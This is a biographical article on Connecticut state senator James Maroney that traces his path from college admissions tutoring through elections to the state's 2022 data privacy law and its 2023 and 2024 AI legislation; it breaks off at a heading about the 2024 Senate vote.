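# James Maroney: career of the Connecticut state senator and his path to AI legislation

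## Education, business and one term in the Connecticut House, to 2018

James Maroney is a Democratic state senator from the coastal city of Milford, Connecticut, and a main author of the state's 2022 consumer privacy law and 2026 artificial intelligence law. He is also known to people who work on technology policy elsewhere. Lawfare's *James Maroney* lists him as a member of the first Leadership Council of the Center for Artificial Intelligence at the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank. *James Maroney*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists talks he has given at its events since January 2022. He previously worked in college admissions.

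### How the General Assembly works

The General Assembly, Connecticut's legislature, has a Senate of 36 members and a House of Representatives of 151, and voters fill every seat every two years. It meets from February to May in even-numbered years and from January to June in odd-numbered ones. According to *The Legislative Process*, a guide from HBRA of Connecticut, the state's home builders' association, a session has thousands of bills, of which two or three hundred become law. A bill can fail at several points.

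A bill goes first to a committee. Connecticut's senators and representatives sit on the same committees, whereas in Congress and most other states each chamber has its own. Each committee has two co-chairs, one from the majority party in each chamber. Co-chairs can "hold" a bill, which means killing it by denying it a public hearing or a vote. The committee can also rewrite a bill completely, combine it with others, or draft a new one. A co-chair who cares about a subject is therefore well placed to bring it back the next year if a bill on it fails.

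Maroney is now the Senate co-chair of the General Law Committee, alongside Representative Roland Lemar. The committee has 22 members, seven of them senators. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's *General Law Committee*, its remit covers the Department of Consumer Protection, fair trade and sales practices, consumer protection, mobile homes, most occupational licensing and alcoholic beverages. Privacy and AI are not listed, but both fall under consumer protection. The General Assembly's *General Law research guide* lists a 2024 brief on artificial intelligence alongside reports on cannabis licensing, home-kitchen food businesses and "do not call" registries.

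After the last committee approves a bill, the legislature's lawyers check it against the constitution and existing law, and two other offices add a cost estimate and a plain-English explanation. The bill then goes on the calendar of one chamber, which debates it, may amend it, and votes. The other chamber has to pass the same text. If it makes changes, the bill goes back to the first chamber, and if the two still disagree, a joint conference committee tries to resolve the differences. A legislator can still attach a dead bill's contents to a live one as an amendment almost until midnight on the last day of the session.

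A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. If he does neither, it becomes law after five days while the legislature is in session, or fifteen days after it adjourns. According to a chart from the Connecticut General Assembly, overriding a veto requires two-thirds of the elected members of each chamber. That is 24 senators and 101 representatives.

Because of those numbers, a veto threat can influence a bill's fate long before the bill reaches the governor's desk. If the governor makes it known that he will not sign a bill and the Senate passes it anyway, House leaders have to decide whether to spend hours of debate, in the last weeks before a fixed deadline, on a measure that can become law only if both chambers override him. If the chambers lack the votes to override, the debate achieves nothing and puts members on record on a contested question. It is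 easier to leave the bill on the calendar, where it dies at midnight on the last day without anyone in the House having voted against it.

Ned Lamont, the Democrat who has been governor since 2019, had a record that made veto threats credible. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that he had vetoed a handful of bills every year and that the legislature had let the vetoes stand. Legislative leaders can still call a vote on a bill they expect him to veto. In 2024 a bill to benefit striking workers passed the Senate in the session's final hour, and later that month Lamont indicated that he would veto it. Maroney's AI bills of 2024 and 2025 each passed the Senate but did not get a vote in the House.

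### Yale, a trading job and First Choice

Maroney was born in Milford and graduated from Jonathan Law High School there in 1992. He then attended Yale as a member of the class of 1996, where he ran track and cross-country and captained the track and field team in his senior year. His degree was probably in economics. BallotReady's *James Maroney*, a page on a voter-information site, and CounselMore's *James Maroney*, an entry in a directory of college counselors, both list that subject, but directories of this kind often print information supplied by the person listed. CBIA's *James Maroney*, a profile by the Connecticut Business and Industry Association, lists a B.A. from Yale without a subject.

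His first job after college is even less well documented. According to BallotReady, he was a stock trader at Heartland Securities from 1997 to 1999. His official biographies omit those years and begin his career with First Choice College Placement, the business he started in Milford in January 1999. They describe him as its founder, while BallotReady lists him as co-founder. BallotReady also lists him as communications coordinator at the Milford Regional Chamber of Commerce from 2001 to 2002.

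First Choice prepared high school students for the SAT and ACT college admissions tests and helped them choose where to apply and write their application essays. The fullest account of the firm is a company press release on a local news site, HamletHub's *Milford-based firm expands with three new locations convenient for SAT prep* (2013). The company said it worked with hundreds of students a year in Connecticut and on Long Island and used a database of scholarships at more than 1,400 colleges. The release announced a deal with a driving school, All-Star Driver, to use its classrooms in Norwalk, Monroe and Wallingford when they were free. Maroney explained that sharing the rooms made sense because both businesses taught high school juniors and seniors. His tutors used iPads and recorded each session for students to review, which is about the closest his published record from these years comes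 to technology.

The firm also ran seminars, donated to scholarships and offered practice tests to the community, some of them free. In March 2019, after indictments in a scheme to cheat students into elite universities, Maroney said in a press release that many families "wrongly focus on getting into a narrow band of schools" when they should look for one that suits the student (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Statement from State Senator James Maroney on College Admissions Scandal*, 2019). According to the 2013 release, his own firm's clients included recruited athletes whom First Choice had helped to reach the test scores they needed for the Ivy League, along with many other kinds of students.

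It is unclear how much he still runs the business. Lawfare describes it as something he did before politics. CBIA gives his occupation as education consultant. BallotReady lists him as still the director of First Choice and, since 2021, also the director of community outreach at a law firm, Drazen Rubin Law. The business and his political career did overlap, because he was already a state representative when the 2013 release came out.

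### The school board and the 119th District

Before joining the legislature, Maroney was active in local education. He was a founding member of the Milford Education Foundation and at one time its president. He also served on the Milford Board of Education and was its majority leader by the fall of 2012. In the Devon Rotary, a local service club, he became president and co-chaired the scholarship committee.

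The 119th House District covered parts of Milford and Orange. Richard Roy, a Democrat who had held the seat since 1993, was retiring. He endorsed Maroney in October 2012, citing his work as majority leader on the school board and his experience building a small business that helped children get to college, according to a campaign release published by Milford CT Matters as *Maroney receives endorsement from longtime State Rep. Roy* (2012). In November Maroney beat the Republican, Pam Staneski, by 5,998 votes to 5,528, according to Connecticut Election History's *2012 Nov 6 :: General Election :: State Representative :: District 119*. He carried both towns, and each candidate had a single party's nomination.

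Maroney served in the House from January 2013 to January 2015. (Some of his biographies give the term as 2012 to 2014, counting from election to election.) He sat on the Higher Education and Employment Advancement Committee, which suited his professional background and is the only part of his House record that his biographies describe. None of them credits him with a bill on technology or privacy from that term. He may have put his name to one, since short biographies omit a lot and many bills never leave committee, but biographies of a politician later known for privacy law would probably have mentioned an early bill in that field.

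His work on higher education outlasted his term. According to his biographies, he was asked to join the state's Planning Commission for Higher Education because of his committee service, and to help write a strategic plan for Connecticut's colleges and universities. In 2015 the legislature made goals from that plan state policy. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Implementing the Recommendations of the Planning Commission for Higher Education* (2015) included a target that at least 40 percent of the state's adults have a bachelor's degree by January 1, 2025. Maroney had lost his seat by then and had no vote on the act. His biographies do not attribute any specific part of the plan to him.

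### The defeat of 2014

Staneski ran again in November 2014 and won by 151 votes, 4,423 to 4,272. This time she had two nominations. Connecticut allows more than one party to nominate the same candidate, a practice that political scientists call fusion voting. The candidate's name then appears on the ballot once for each party. A voter may choose it on either line, and officials add the lines together. Ballotpedia's *Pam Staneski* identifies her second line as that of the Independent Party, a minor party despite its name. The returns by town, from Connecticut Election History's *2014 Nov 4 :: General Election :: State Representative :: District 119* and the matching page for 2012, look like this:

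| | Maroney, Democratic | Staneski, Republican line | Staneski, Independent line | Maroney's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Milford | 5,058 | 4,711 | none | +347 |
| 2012, Orange | 940 | 817 | none | +123 |
| **2012, total** | **5,998** | **5,528** | **none** | **+470** |
| 2014, Milford | 3,653 | 3,545 | 232 | −124 |
| 2014, Orange | 619 | 625 | 21 | −27 |
| **2014, total** | **4,272** | **4,170** | **253** | **−151** |

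Staneski finished 102 votes behind Maroney on the Republican line alone, but another 253 votes on the Independent line put her ahead. The second line did not necessarily decide the election, because many of those 253 voters would presumably have voted for her on the Republican line without an Independent one.

Staneski would probably have won without the second line, but by less, though we can't tell from the returns what the 253 people who used it would have done. If none of them had switched to Maroney and some had skipped the race, she would have needed 103 of them to vote for her on the Republican line. If all of them had voted for one candidate or the other, she would have needed 178, or about 70 percent. Neither share looks hard to reach among people who had just voted for her. A second line can still matter in a race this close, because it gives voters who dislike the major party a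 way to support its candidate, and because a minor party that runs its own candidate might draw those votes away.

Lower turnout probably hurt him more. The 2014 election, unlike the one in 2012, had no presidential contest, and the total vote in the district fell by about a quarter, from 11,526 to 8,695. Staneski's vote fell by 20 percent and Maroney's by 29 percent. Some of his 2012 supporters may have switched to her, but most of the missing votes must belong to people who did not vote in the race. He lost by 151 votes, so he would have kept the seat if 76 of her voters had chosen him.

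Maroney was out of the legislature for four years. He had a chance to return when Gayle Slossberg, a state senator since 2005, decided not to run again in the 14th Senate District, which covers Milford, Orange, West Haven and Woodbridge. He announced his candidacy on March 12, 2018. According to The Orange Times' *Milford Native James Maroney Announces Candidacy For State Senate*, he named graduates leaving Connecticut after college, the state budget, wages and economic growth as problems, and cited his experience as a former representative and small business owner as his qualification. He did not mention data privacy or artificial intelligence. In November he again faced Pam Staneski. Connecticut Election History's *Pam Staneski (R)* shows that Maroney won, and that this time he was the candidate with a second ballot line, from the Working Families Party.

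## Election to the State Senate and the data privacy law, 2018 to 2023

The 2018 race was the third between Maroney and Staneski, who gave up her House seat to run. Bisceglia's *Staneski, Maroney Debate For The 14th* describes their debate that September in a packed church hall in Milford. They argued first about guns. Staneski defended her opposition to a ban on bump stocks, devices that make a semiautomatic weapon fire much like an automatic one. Maroney agreed that gun laws could have unintended consequences, but criticized her for also opposing a bill to take guns from people under temporary restraining orders. On the budget, she said he had voted to raise spending by roughly 10 percent during his House term. He replied that the Republicans' own budget raised fees by hundreds of millions of dollars, and that if the fees he voted for counted as taxes, so did hers. They agreed on most other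 questions, and he praised her work against substance abuse. Bisceglia's account does not mention technology.

Maroney won by 1,038 votes. His later races, each against a new opponent, were more comfortable, according to Connecticut Election History's *James J. Maroney (D)* for 2018 and Connecticut Election History's *James Maroney (D)* for the years since:

| Year | Republican opponent | Maroney's votes | Opponent's votes | Maroney's share |
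|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Pam Staneski | 21,926 | 20,888 | 51.2% |
| 2020 | Michael Southworth | 30,670 | 22,830 | 57.3% |
| 2022 | Kim-Marie Mullin | 21,640 | 17,721 | 55.0% |
| 2024 | Steven Johnstone | 28,501 | 22,396 | 56.0% |

In the last three of these elections, he also ran on the Independent Party line, which Staneski had used when she beat him in 2014.

### Committee posts

Maroney's first leadership post in the Senate was co-chair of the Aging Committee. In April 2019 he was promoting a public database of people who had abused elderly or disabled adults, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Bill to Create Elder and Disabled Adult Abuse Offender Database* (2019). On January 17, 2020, Senate President Pro Tempore Martin Looney made him Senate co-chair of the General Law Committee, as part of a reshuffle announced in Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senate President Pro Tempore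 Looney Announces New Committee Assignments* (2020). Maroney stayed on Aging as vice chair. A Connecticut General Assembly committee list for 2019 and 2020 also shows him as co-chair of Veterans' Affairs and a member of the committees on finance, higher education, human services, and government administration and elections.

Looney reappointed Maroney to General Law in December 2020, and he began his second term as its co-chair in January 2021. He also became co-chair of the Regulation Review Committee, which approves rules that state agencies propose, and vice chair of Veterans' Affairs. Looney renewed the General Law appointment in December 2022 and December 2024, when he also made Maroney vice chair of Energy and Technology.

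There is little sign that Maroney wanted to chair the General Law Committee because of privacy. In his 2020 announcement, Looney gave no reason for the choice beyond the "strengths and policy priorities" of the caucus as a whole. In West Haven Voice's report on the reappointment, *Maroney tapped to chair law panel* (2020), Maroney talked about veterans, agency regulations, fair trade and consumer protection.

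### A task force and a dead bill, 2019 and 2020

Bob Duff, the Senate majority leader, had started work on a privacy bill in 2017, while Maroney was out of office. Senate Bill 1108, a more ambitious attempt in 2019, followed California's Consumer Privacy Act. At the Government Administration and Elections Committee, business groups objected that it would reach far beyond big companies and could impose major data management duties on a shop with modest web traffic or steady credit card sales. According to CBIA's *State Lawmakers Call for Consumer Privacy Study* (2019), many legislators had thought the bill applied only to large businesses. The committee replaced the bill with a study.

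The Connecticut General Assembly's Special Act 19-24, *An Act Establishing a Task Force Concerning Consumer Privacy* (2019), created a 12-member task force to look for ways to protect privacy "while not overly burdening the businesses in this state." The insurance and retail industries each had a seat, as did consumer and privacy groups. The task force also had to consider which parts of California's law would work in Connecticut.

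Others wrote the 2019 bill, and Maroney's part in it was probably small. He seems to have been on the committee that cut the bill down, since the 2019–20 member list includes him and he was not among the members added in the January 2020 reshuffle. He probably also voted for the task force on the Senate floor. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019) gives the vote as 33 to 0, with 20 of the 22 Democrats in favor and the other two not voting.

 

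The act assigned the General Law Committee's staff to the task force and made the committee one of two that would receive its report, due by January 1, 2020. Maroney became the committee's Senate co-chair sixteen days after that deadline.

In February 2020 the General Law Committee introduced its own privacy bill, Senate Bill 134. McConney Moore (2020) backed it for the American Civil Liberties Union of Connecticut in *Written Testimony Supporting Senate Bill 134, An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy*. She wrote that the bill would let consumers find out what a business had collected about them, have it deleted and stop its sale, and would let people sue if their data leaked in a breach. The committee scheduled a hearing for February 25, but the bill went no further, according to LegiScan's *CT SB00134* (2020). The COVID-19 pandemic closed the Capitol a few weeks later, which is probably much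 of the reason.

The printed bill lists only the committee as its introducer, so Maroney's own contribution is hard to measure. As co-chair he could have held the bill in committee, and he evidently regarded it as his. In 2022 he told CT Mirror, a nonprofit news site, that he was on his "third try" at consumer privacy legislation, which makes sense if he counted the 2020 bill as the first.

### How the 2021 privacy bill failed

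The privacy law blog Byte Back named Maroney as the author of the 2021 privacy bill, Senate Bill 893, which he and Duff promoted together. It would have let people see, correct, delete and copy the data that companies held on them, and opt out of its use for targeted advertising. LegiScan's *CT SB00893* (2021) shows that the General Law Committee approved the bill 18 to 0 in March and that it reached the Senate calendar on April 8. The Senate then referred it to two more committees. Judiciary approved it 38 to 0 in early May, and Appropriations then approved it 34 to 15. The bill returned to the Senate calendar on May 18 and was still there when the session ended three weeks later.

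Many of the strongest supporters of a privacy law were unhappy with this one. Consumer Reports asked legislators to at least match California's standard. On June 7, two days before adjournment, six consumer and digital rights groups wrote in Consumer Federation of America's *Support Senator Duff’s Amendment to the Privacy Bill, SB 893* (2021) that the bill was nearly identical to Virginia's new law, which they considered the worst in the nation. They said the bill exempted many businesses and much personal data, and let companies charge people more for using their rights. They also objected to its "right to cure," which would let a company avoid a penalty by fixing a violation after the authorities found it.

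The groups wanted the Senate to adopt an amendment that Duff, Maroney's closest ally on privacy, proposed in the last days of the session. It would have replaced the bill's entire text, covered most kinds of business, and created a privacy commission with power to enforce the law. The Senate did not vote on the bill or the amendment.

Senate leaders then put the privacy provisions in Senate Bill 1202, an 837-page bill to carry out the state budget, which the Senate passed in a special session on June 15. The House removed the provisions with a one-sentence amendment striking sections 66 to 77, as Bloomberg Law's *Stealth Conn. Privacy Bill Nearly Slipped Past Radar* (2021) reported. "The lobbyists win. The consumers lose," Duff said afterward. The text in the budget bill seems to have been the committee's version rather than Duff's, because Bloomberg Law described it as the full text of SB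 893 and close to Virginia's law. The consumer groups might therefore have disagreed with Duff, since a week earlier they had said the committee's version offered only "the illusion of privacy."

Press releases from Maroney's office disagree about whether the 2021 bill received a vote because the Senate passed its contents as part of the budget bill. In January 2022, Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Plans to Reintroduce Data Privacy Bill* (2022) stated that the legislature had never voted on the 2021 bill. This is correct for SB 893 itself, since LegiScan's history has no floor vote on it in either chamber. That April, Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Data Privacy Bill* (2022) stated that the Senate had passed it, which is correct for the budget bill.

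### The working group

After this defeat, Maroney decided to build a coalition first and work out the policy with its members, according to IAPP's *Then there were five*. In the fall of 2021 he formed a working group to prepare a bill for the next session. Its members included privacy lawyer Dave Stauss of Husch Blackwell, lawyer Dena Castricone, Marian Breeze of the data company Archive360, and Consumer Reports. The Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Enacting a Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law* (2022) credits Duff with directing the creation of the working groups and Maroney with leading them in negotiations with industry and merchants.

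The timing was useful because the 2022 session was short, and opponents can often defeat a bill in a short session by delaying it. The group settled arguments in the fall that could otherwise have taken up floor time in the spring.

Maroney also spent much of two years talking to lobbyists and advocates in other states. He wanted companies doing business in several states to be able to follow Connecticut's law without building a separate system for it, which he called interoperability. The resulting bill, Senate Bill 6, stayed close to Colorado's 2021 law, which was stricter than Virginia's but less strict than California's. Looney put it on the Senate Democrats' agenda for the year.

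There was still no full agreement on the bill when the session began. The General Law Committee approved it 14 to 4 on March 15, down from a unanimous vote in 2021, and the Judiciary Committee approved it by an even narrower margin. Maroney told CT Mirror that he had already dealt with many of the objections and was negotiating others. The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0 on April 20 and the House 144 to 5 on April 28, and Lamont signed it on May 10, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2022). It became Public Act 22-15, the Connecticut Data Privacy Act, and most of it took effect on July 1, 2023. Connecticut was the fifth state with such a law, after California, Virginia, Colorado and Utah.

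### What the Connecticut Data Privacy Act does

Consumers can find out what data a company holds about them, correct it, delete it and get a copy. They can also tell the company not to sell it or use it for targeted advertising or certain kinds of profiling. For consumers under 16, the company needs consent first. Companies have to publish a privacy policy, collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, keep it secure, and get consent before they process sensitive data. They may not discriminate against people who use their rights.

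The act also requires companies to honor global opt-out signals. A person can turn on the signal once in a browser, which then sends it to every site the person visits. Stauss told IAPP that Connecticut had "arguably the most consumer-friendly opt-out provisions" of any state, because people could opt out without proving who they were. Breeze pointed to the right to delete, which she believed covered data a company had obtained elsewhere as well as data the consumer had provided. Future of Privacy Forum's *Party of Five* singled out the limits on facial recognition and the protections for adolescents.

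The act covers businesses that hold data on more than 100,000 consumers, or on more than 25,000 if they get at least a quarter of their revenue from selling that data. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act.

Business won several concessions:

- Data that a business processes only to complete a payment is exempt. This answered the complaint about credit card sales that had helped sink the 2019 bill. Castricone said it was meant for convenience stores, restaurants and similar businesses, although she would have kept the data security duties for those that did not meet the card industry's own standards.
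- A business is not liable for a vendor's violation if it has a contract with the vendor and did not know that the vendor intended to break the law.
- Until December 31, 2024, companies had a right to cure violations. Consumer groups had attacked this provision in 2021, and its expiry was the compromise.
- Consumers cannot sue companies for violations, as they could have done after a data breach under the 2020 bill.

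It is unclear which of these terms came from the working group and which from later bargaining in the legislature. The age limit, at least, was still undecided in early April, when the version before the Senate required consent for everyone under 18 and Maroney said the age might fall to 13 or 16.

### Critics on both sides

At the committee hearing, business groups complained about compliance costs and said the bill duplicated existing rules. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, warned that the bill could reduce access to free, ad-supported websites and harm businesses of all sizes and tens of thousands of advertising-related jobs in Connecticut. Hospitals and utilities were among those that wanted exemptions for certain types of organizations. All of them were responding to an early draft, and some of their complaints no longer applied to the final text.

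Consumer Reports wanted stronger rights, and a trial lawyers' group wanted consumers to be able to sue. Attorney General William Tong supported the bill but worried about "sweeping exemptions" that could weaken it. In the House, according to Inside Investigator's *Data privacy bill clears legislature with sweeping bipartisan support*, Republican Christie Carpino voted for the bill but wanted it to require parental consent up to age 18. Craig Fishbein, the only one of the five opponents to speak, mainly objected that the chairman of General Law, not a bipartisan group, would control appointments to a new task force.

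Consumer Reports and Stauss both praised the law and Maroney, and Stauss said it was much harder to pass a good privacy law than a bad one. Both had taken part in the working group, so they were partly praising their own work. Still, Consumer Reports had asked for a stronger bill in 2021 and again in 2022, so its approval is decent evidence that the final law was better for consumers than SB 893. Maroney had kept its support while winning over nearly every Republican in the legislature, many of whom cared most about small businesses.

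### The 2023 additions

When Looney reappointed him in December 2022, Maroney said he would work to expand children's online protections, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Reappointed to Chair of General Law Committee* (2022). The legislature amended the privacy act in 2023 and passed the state-government AI law in the same session. NewDEAL Leaders, a network of Democratic state and local officials, credits Maroney with both.

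One set of amendments deals with health data. Federal medical privacy law applies mainly to health care providers and insurers, and leaves out much of what people reveal to apps and websites. Connecticut now requires companies to get consent before selling data that identifies a consumer's physical or mental health condition, including data on reproductive care. It also bars companies from setting up a virtual boundary around a reproductive or mental health clinic to track visitors or send them messages about their health.

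The other amendments protect minors under 18, the age Carpino had wanted, although teenagers can give consent for themselves. Since October 2024, online services have had to take reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to users they know to be minors. Attorney General Tong's office reported in its *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* that it had widened its enforcement priorities as the new rules on minors and health data took effect.

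## How he came to lead on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2024

Maroney came to AI through his work on privacy. The 2022 privacy law created a task force to follow what other states were doing about privacy and then look at related topics, including AI. In late October 2023, he said on *Connecticut Senators on the Cutting Edge*, an episode of the cybersecurity podcast CyberSound, that the legislature had set up the task force before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its members were thinking mainly about software that makes or guides decisions about people. He mentioned two cases from *Automating Inequality*, a book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks. In Indiana, an automated system had pushed people off food stamps. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software helped officials screen calls about child abuse and decide which families to investigate. Both cases involved governments, and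 he decided to start by regulating Connecticut's own government.

His committee post mattered too. Tony Hwang, a Republican senator who had worked with him on privacy, said on the same episode that people would expect bills on AI and privacy to come out of the Energy and Technology Committee. He said they started in General Law because Maroney chaired it and knew the subject.

Maroney was also thinking about private companies early on. In the Connecticut Senate Democrats' May 2023 release, *State Senator James Maroney Leads Passage of Bill That Regulates Artificial Intelligence*, he said that hiring algorithms had discriminated by age and that some lending algorithms had charged higher interest rates based on race. The release also summarized testimony from the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities about software that predicts crime. This software relies on past records, so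 it sends more officers to neighborhoods that police already patrol heavily. The officers make more arrests there, while the same crimes elsewhere go unaddressed.

In later interviews he relied more on business examples. In February 2025, in Connecticut Public's *Will Connecticut finally regulate artificial intelligence?*, he cited an Amazon hiring tool that had learned to prefer men because most of the company's technologists were men, and surveys in which 50 to 70 percent of large landlords used AI to screen tenants. He was promoting a bill on private companies at the time, so the 2023 interview is probably a better guide to what first interested him.

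He said on the podcast that he saw more good than harm in AI. He talked about Yale research on spotting heart problems in echocardiograms two to five years early, wearable devices that could warn of a stroke, and state services that would be easier to use. He wanted AI to be tested before release, and he compared this to the COVID-19 vaccines, which were tested even in an emergency.

He seems to have learned about AI mostly by holding meetings on it, and Hwang recalled "hours and hours" of them. The speakers in the fall of 2023 included Washington State's chief privacy officer and an expert from the consulting firm Deloitte, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*. In April 2024 he went to a legislative conference on AI in Palo Alto, California, with Looney and Duff.

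### The 2023 state-government AI law

Maroney wrote Senate Bill 1103, which passed the Senate unanimously in May 2023. Lamont signed it on June 7 as Public Act 23-16. The text, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), sets out a sequence of duties:

- By the end of 2023, and every year after that, the Department of Administrative Services has to list every AI system that state agencies use. The public list gives the system's name, vendor and purpose, and shows whether it makes or supports decisions and whether anyone assessed its impact before the agency started using it.
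- By February 1, 2024, the Office of Policy and Management, which is the governor's budget and policy office, had to write rules for buying, using and checking AI systems.
- Since that date, an agency may not introduce an AI system until it has assessed whether the system would cause unlawful discrimination or an unlawful disparate impact, meaning that it would harm one group more than others even if nobody intended it to. The Department of Administrative Services also has to keep checking systems already in use.

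The state courts have the same duties for their own systems. Businesses that sign contracts with the state must agree to follow the Connecticut Data Privacy Act.

The act leaves each agency to assess its own systems. Maroney said on the podcast that the rules would set the form of the assessments and who did them. An earlier version of the bill would have created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and an advisory board, but the final act dropped both, according to IAPP's *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI*.

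By October 26, 2023, officials had checked more than 800 of the state's roughly 1,400 computer applications and found only five that used AI. That is surprisingly few, since the act counts any use of machine learning as AI. The count was also likely to go out of date quickly because, as one of the podcast's hosts pointed out, vendors were adding AI to existing products through routine updates.

The act also created a 21-member working group to study AI in government and recommend laws for private business. Maroney co-chaired it as Senate co-chair of the General Law Committee. Another co-chair, Nick Donofrio, was a former IBM executive vice president who represented the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering. Ten members could vote, and four of those seats went to companies that develop or use AI and their trade associations. Maroney had no vote, but he appointed one of the voting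 members, and his committee staffed the group and received its report.

The group finished its report in February 2024. Maroney had told the Hartford Business Journal the previous fall that it was likely to recommend, or was still considering, requiring companies to test their AI systems for possible harm, certify that they had done so, and tell people when they used AI. The attorney general would enforce the rules. He also expected proposals on marking AI-generated media, training workers, and encouraging useful AI in medicine, education and business. Most of this went into the bill he introduced later that winter.

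Chris DiPentima, head of the Connecticut Business and Industry Association, was already concerned about the cost of broad impact assessments. N. Kane Bennett, a lawyer who co-chaired the state bar association's committee on generative AI, argued that discrimination was already illegal, with or without AI. He also thought new rules would favor large corporations, which have compliance departments. Donofrio did not expect the proposals to cost anyone "a tremendous amount of money."

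### The multistate working group

Pluribus News' *Q&A* identifies Maroney as a co-founder of the multistate working group, which began meeting in the fall of 2023 with dozens of lawmakers of both parties from more than half the states. They wanted a shared understanding of AI and common definitions to use in their own bills. Maroney had wanted the same interoperability for his privacy law. On the podcast he compared the parts of these bills to Lego blocks. One state might regulate hiring software and another facial recognition, but a company would recognize each part wherever it appeared.

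The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, ran the meetings. Its web page *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes open sessions with outside experts alternating with closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. Participants agreed not to share details of what anyone said. A steering committee of officials from both parties, chaired by Maroney, chose the topics and speakers. The group did not endorse model bills, though its members could write their own.

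In Government Technology's *Conn. Lawmaker Leads Large-Scale Talks on AI Regulations*, Maroney said that by the fall of 2024 the multistate group of lawmakers was meeting twice a month, and that only North Dakota, Alabama and Indiana had no lawmakers taking part. He said the group was concentrating on "known harms" such as discrimination in housing and hiring. Future of Privacy Forum (2024) counted more than 200 members from over 45 states that October, and The Privacy Advisor Podcast (2025) still put membership above 200 at the end of January 2025. Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senators Looney, Duff & Maroney Sign onto Multi-State-Authored Artificial Intelligence Op-Ed* (2024) reported that 62 lawmakers from 32 states published an open letter in December 2024 calling for state AI laws.

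### Why the group paused

The group stopped meeting after its organizer, FPF, withdrew on February 25, 2025. FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, said that critics of state AI laws had made false claims about FPF and that he did not want them to damage its reputation for neutrality. In April, Maroney said the group was "on pause" until a new organization could convene it, according to Privacy Daily's *Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*.

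In January, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, publicly challenged Polonetsky about FPF's part in promoting the bills, which R Street considered bad for innovation. On April 7, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded records from FPF. In his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he questioned whether Biden-era federal grants had influenced FPF's work with the states, and described Connecticut's bill as serving FPF priorities such as preventing disparate impact.

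The letter cannot have caused FPF's withdrawal, which came six weeks earlier. The letter's description of the Connecticut bill is also weak, because Maroney had included disparate impact in the 2023 state-government law before the multistate group existed. Polonetsky had already denied that the grants paid for FPF's work with the group. FPF may still have been worried about its standing with the new Trump administration. In his statement about the grants, Polonetsky also agreed with Vice President JD Vance that European-style regulation would not work in the United States.

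Consumer groups had the opposite complaint, that the members' bills were too easy on companies. According to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for 'hiding' work*, the bills waived many duties if a person reviewed the AI's output, and consumer groups feared that this person would approve whatever the system produced. The human resources company Workday endorsed the group's efforts while facing a lawsuit over alleged discrimination by its own hiring tool. More than 90 percent of FPF's funding came from the private sector. In June 2024, Maroney had joined an FPF leadership council alongside representatives of Microsoft, Google, Visa and Salesforce, according to Connecticut Senate Democrats' *State Senator James Maroney Joins Leadership Council of Future of Privacy Forum* (2024).

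These ties gave companies access to the people writing the bills, but there is no evidence that companies wrote the bills themselves. Maroney said FPF was "purely providing administrative support," and FPF said its member companies could take part only when the steering committee invited one of their experts. Outsiders have little way to check these accounts because many sessions were closed and FPF named only the steering committee.

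In May 2025 some of the members were working together again on a letter against a proposed ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reported that by July members were planning to discuss a formal structure for the group.

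### The 2024 AI bill

Maroney wrote his first bill on private companies' use of AI with help from the multistate group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). Looney and Duff made it Senate Bill 2, a number that marked it as a priority for Senate Democrats.

The bill's main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The committee's version, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined this as any condition in which an AI system materially increases the risk of unjustified differential treatment or impact based on age, race, sex, disability or another protected trait. The bill covered high-risk AI systems, which the version that passed the Senate defined as those that made a "consequential decision" or were a substantial factor in one. Such decisions included those about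 jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services, essential government services and parts of criminal justice.

Suppose a software company sells a tool that screens job applications, and an employer buys it. The company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. Both would have had to take reasonable care to protect applicants from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The developer would also have had to supply a general statement of what the tool was for. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), from the state business association, which opposed the bill, uses a similar example to explain the employer's duties:

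- It would assess the tool's impact and run a program to manage the risks.
- It would tell applicants that they were dealing with a high-risk AI system.
- It would give each rejected applicant the main reason, including how much the AI had contributed and what data it had used.
- It would let applicants correct wrong data and appeal, with a human review if that was technically feasible.

If the attorney general had sued a company that did the required paperwork, the court would have presumed that the company had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise.

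The bill exempted employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff from the reporting and notification duties if they did not train the system on their own data. CBIA thought the exemption would help few of them, because hiring software would presumably need tuning with the employer's data and the bill did not define "training." The missing definition was a real problem, but a small firm that used the software without tuning it would still have been exempt.

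The bill would also have made it a crime to spread deceptive AI-generated media in election campaigns or to spread fake intimate images of real people without their consent. It would have required digital watermarks on AI-generated images. Other sections dealt with training, including an online AI Academy for residents.

### The Senate vote and the veto threat

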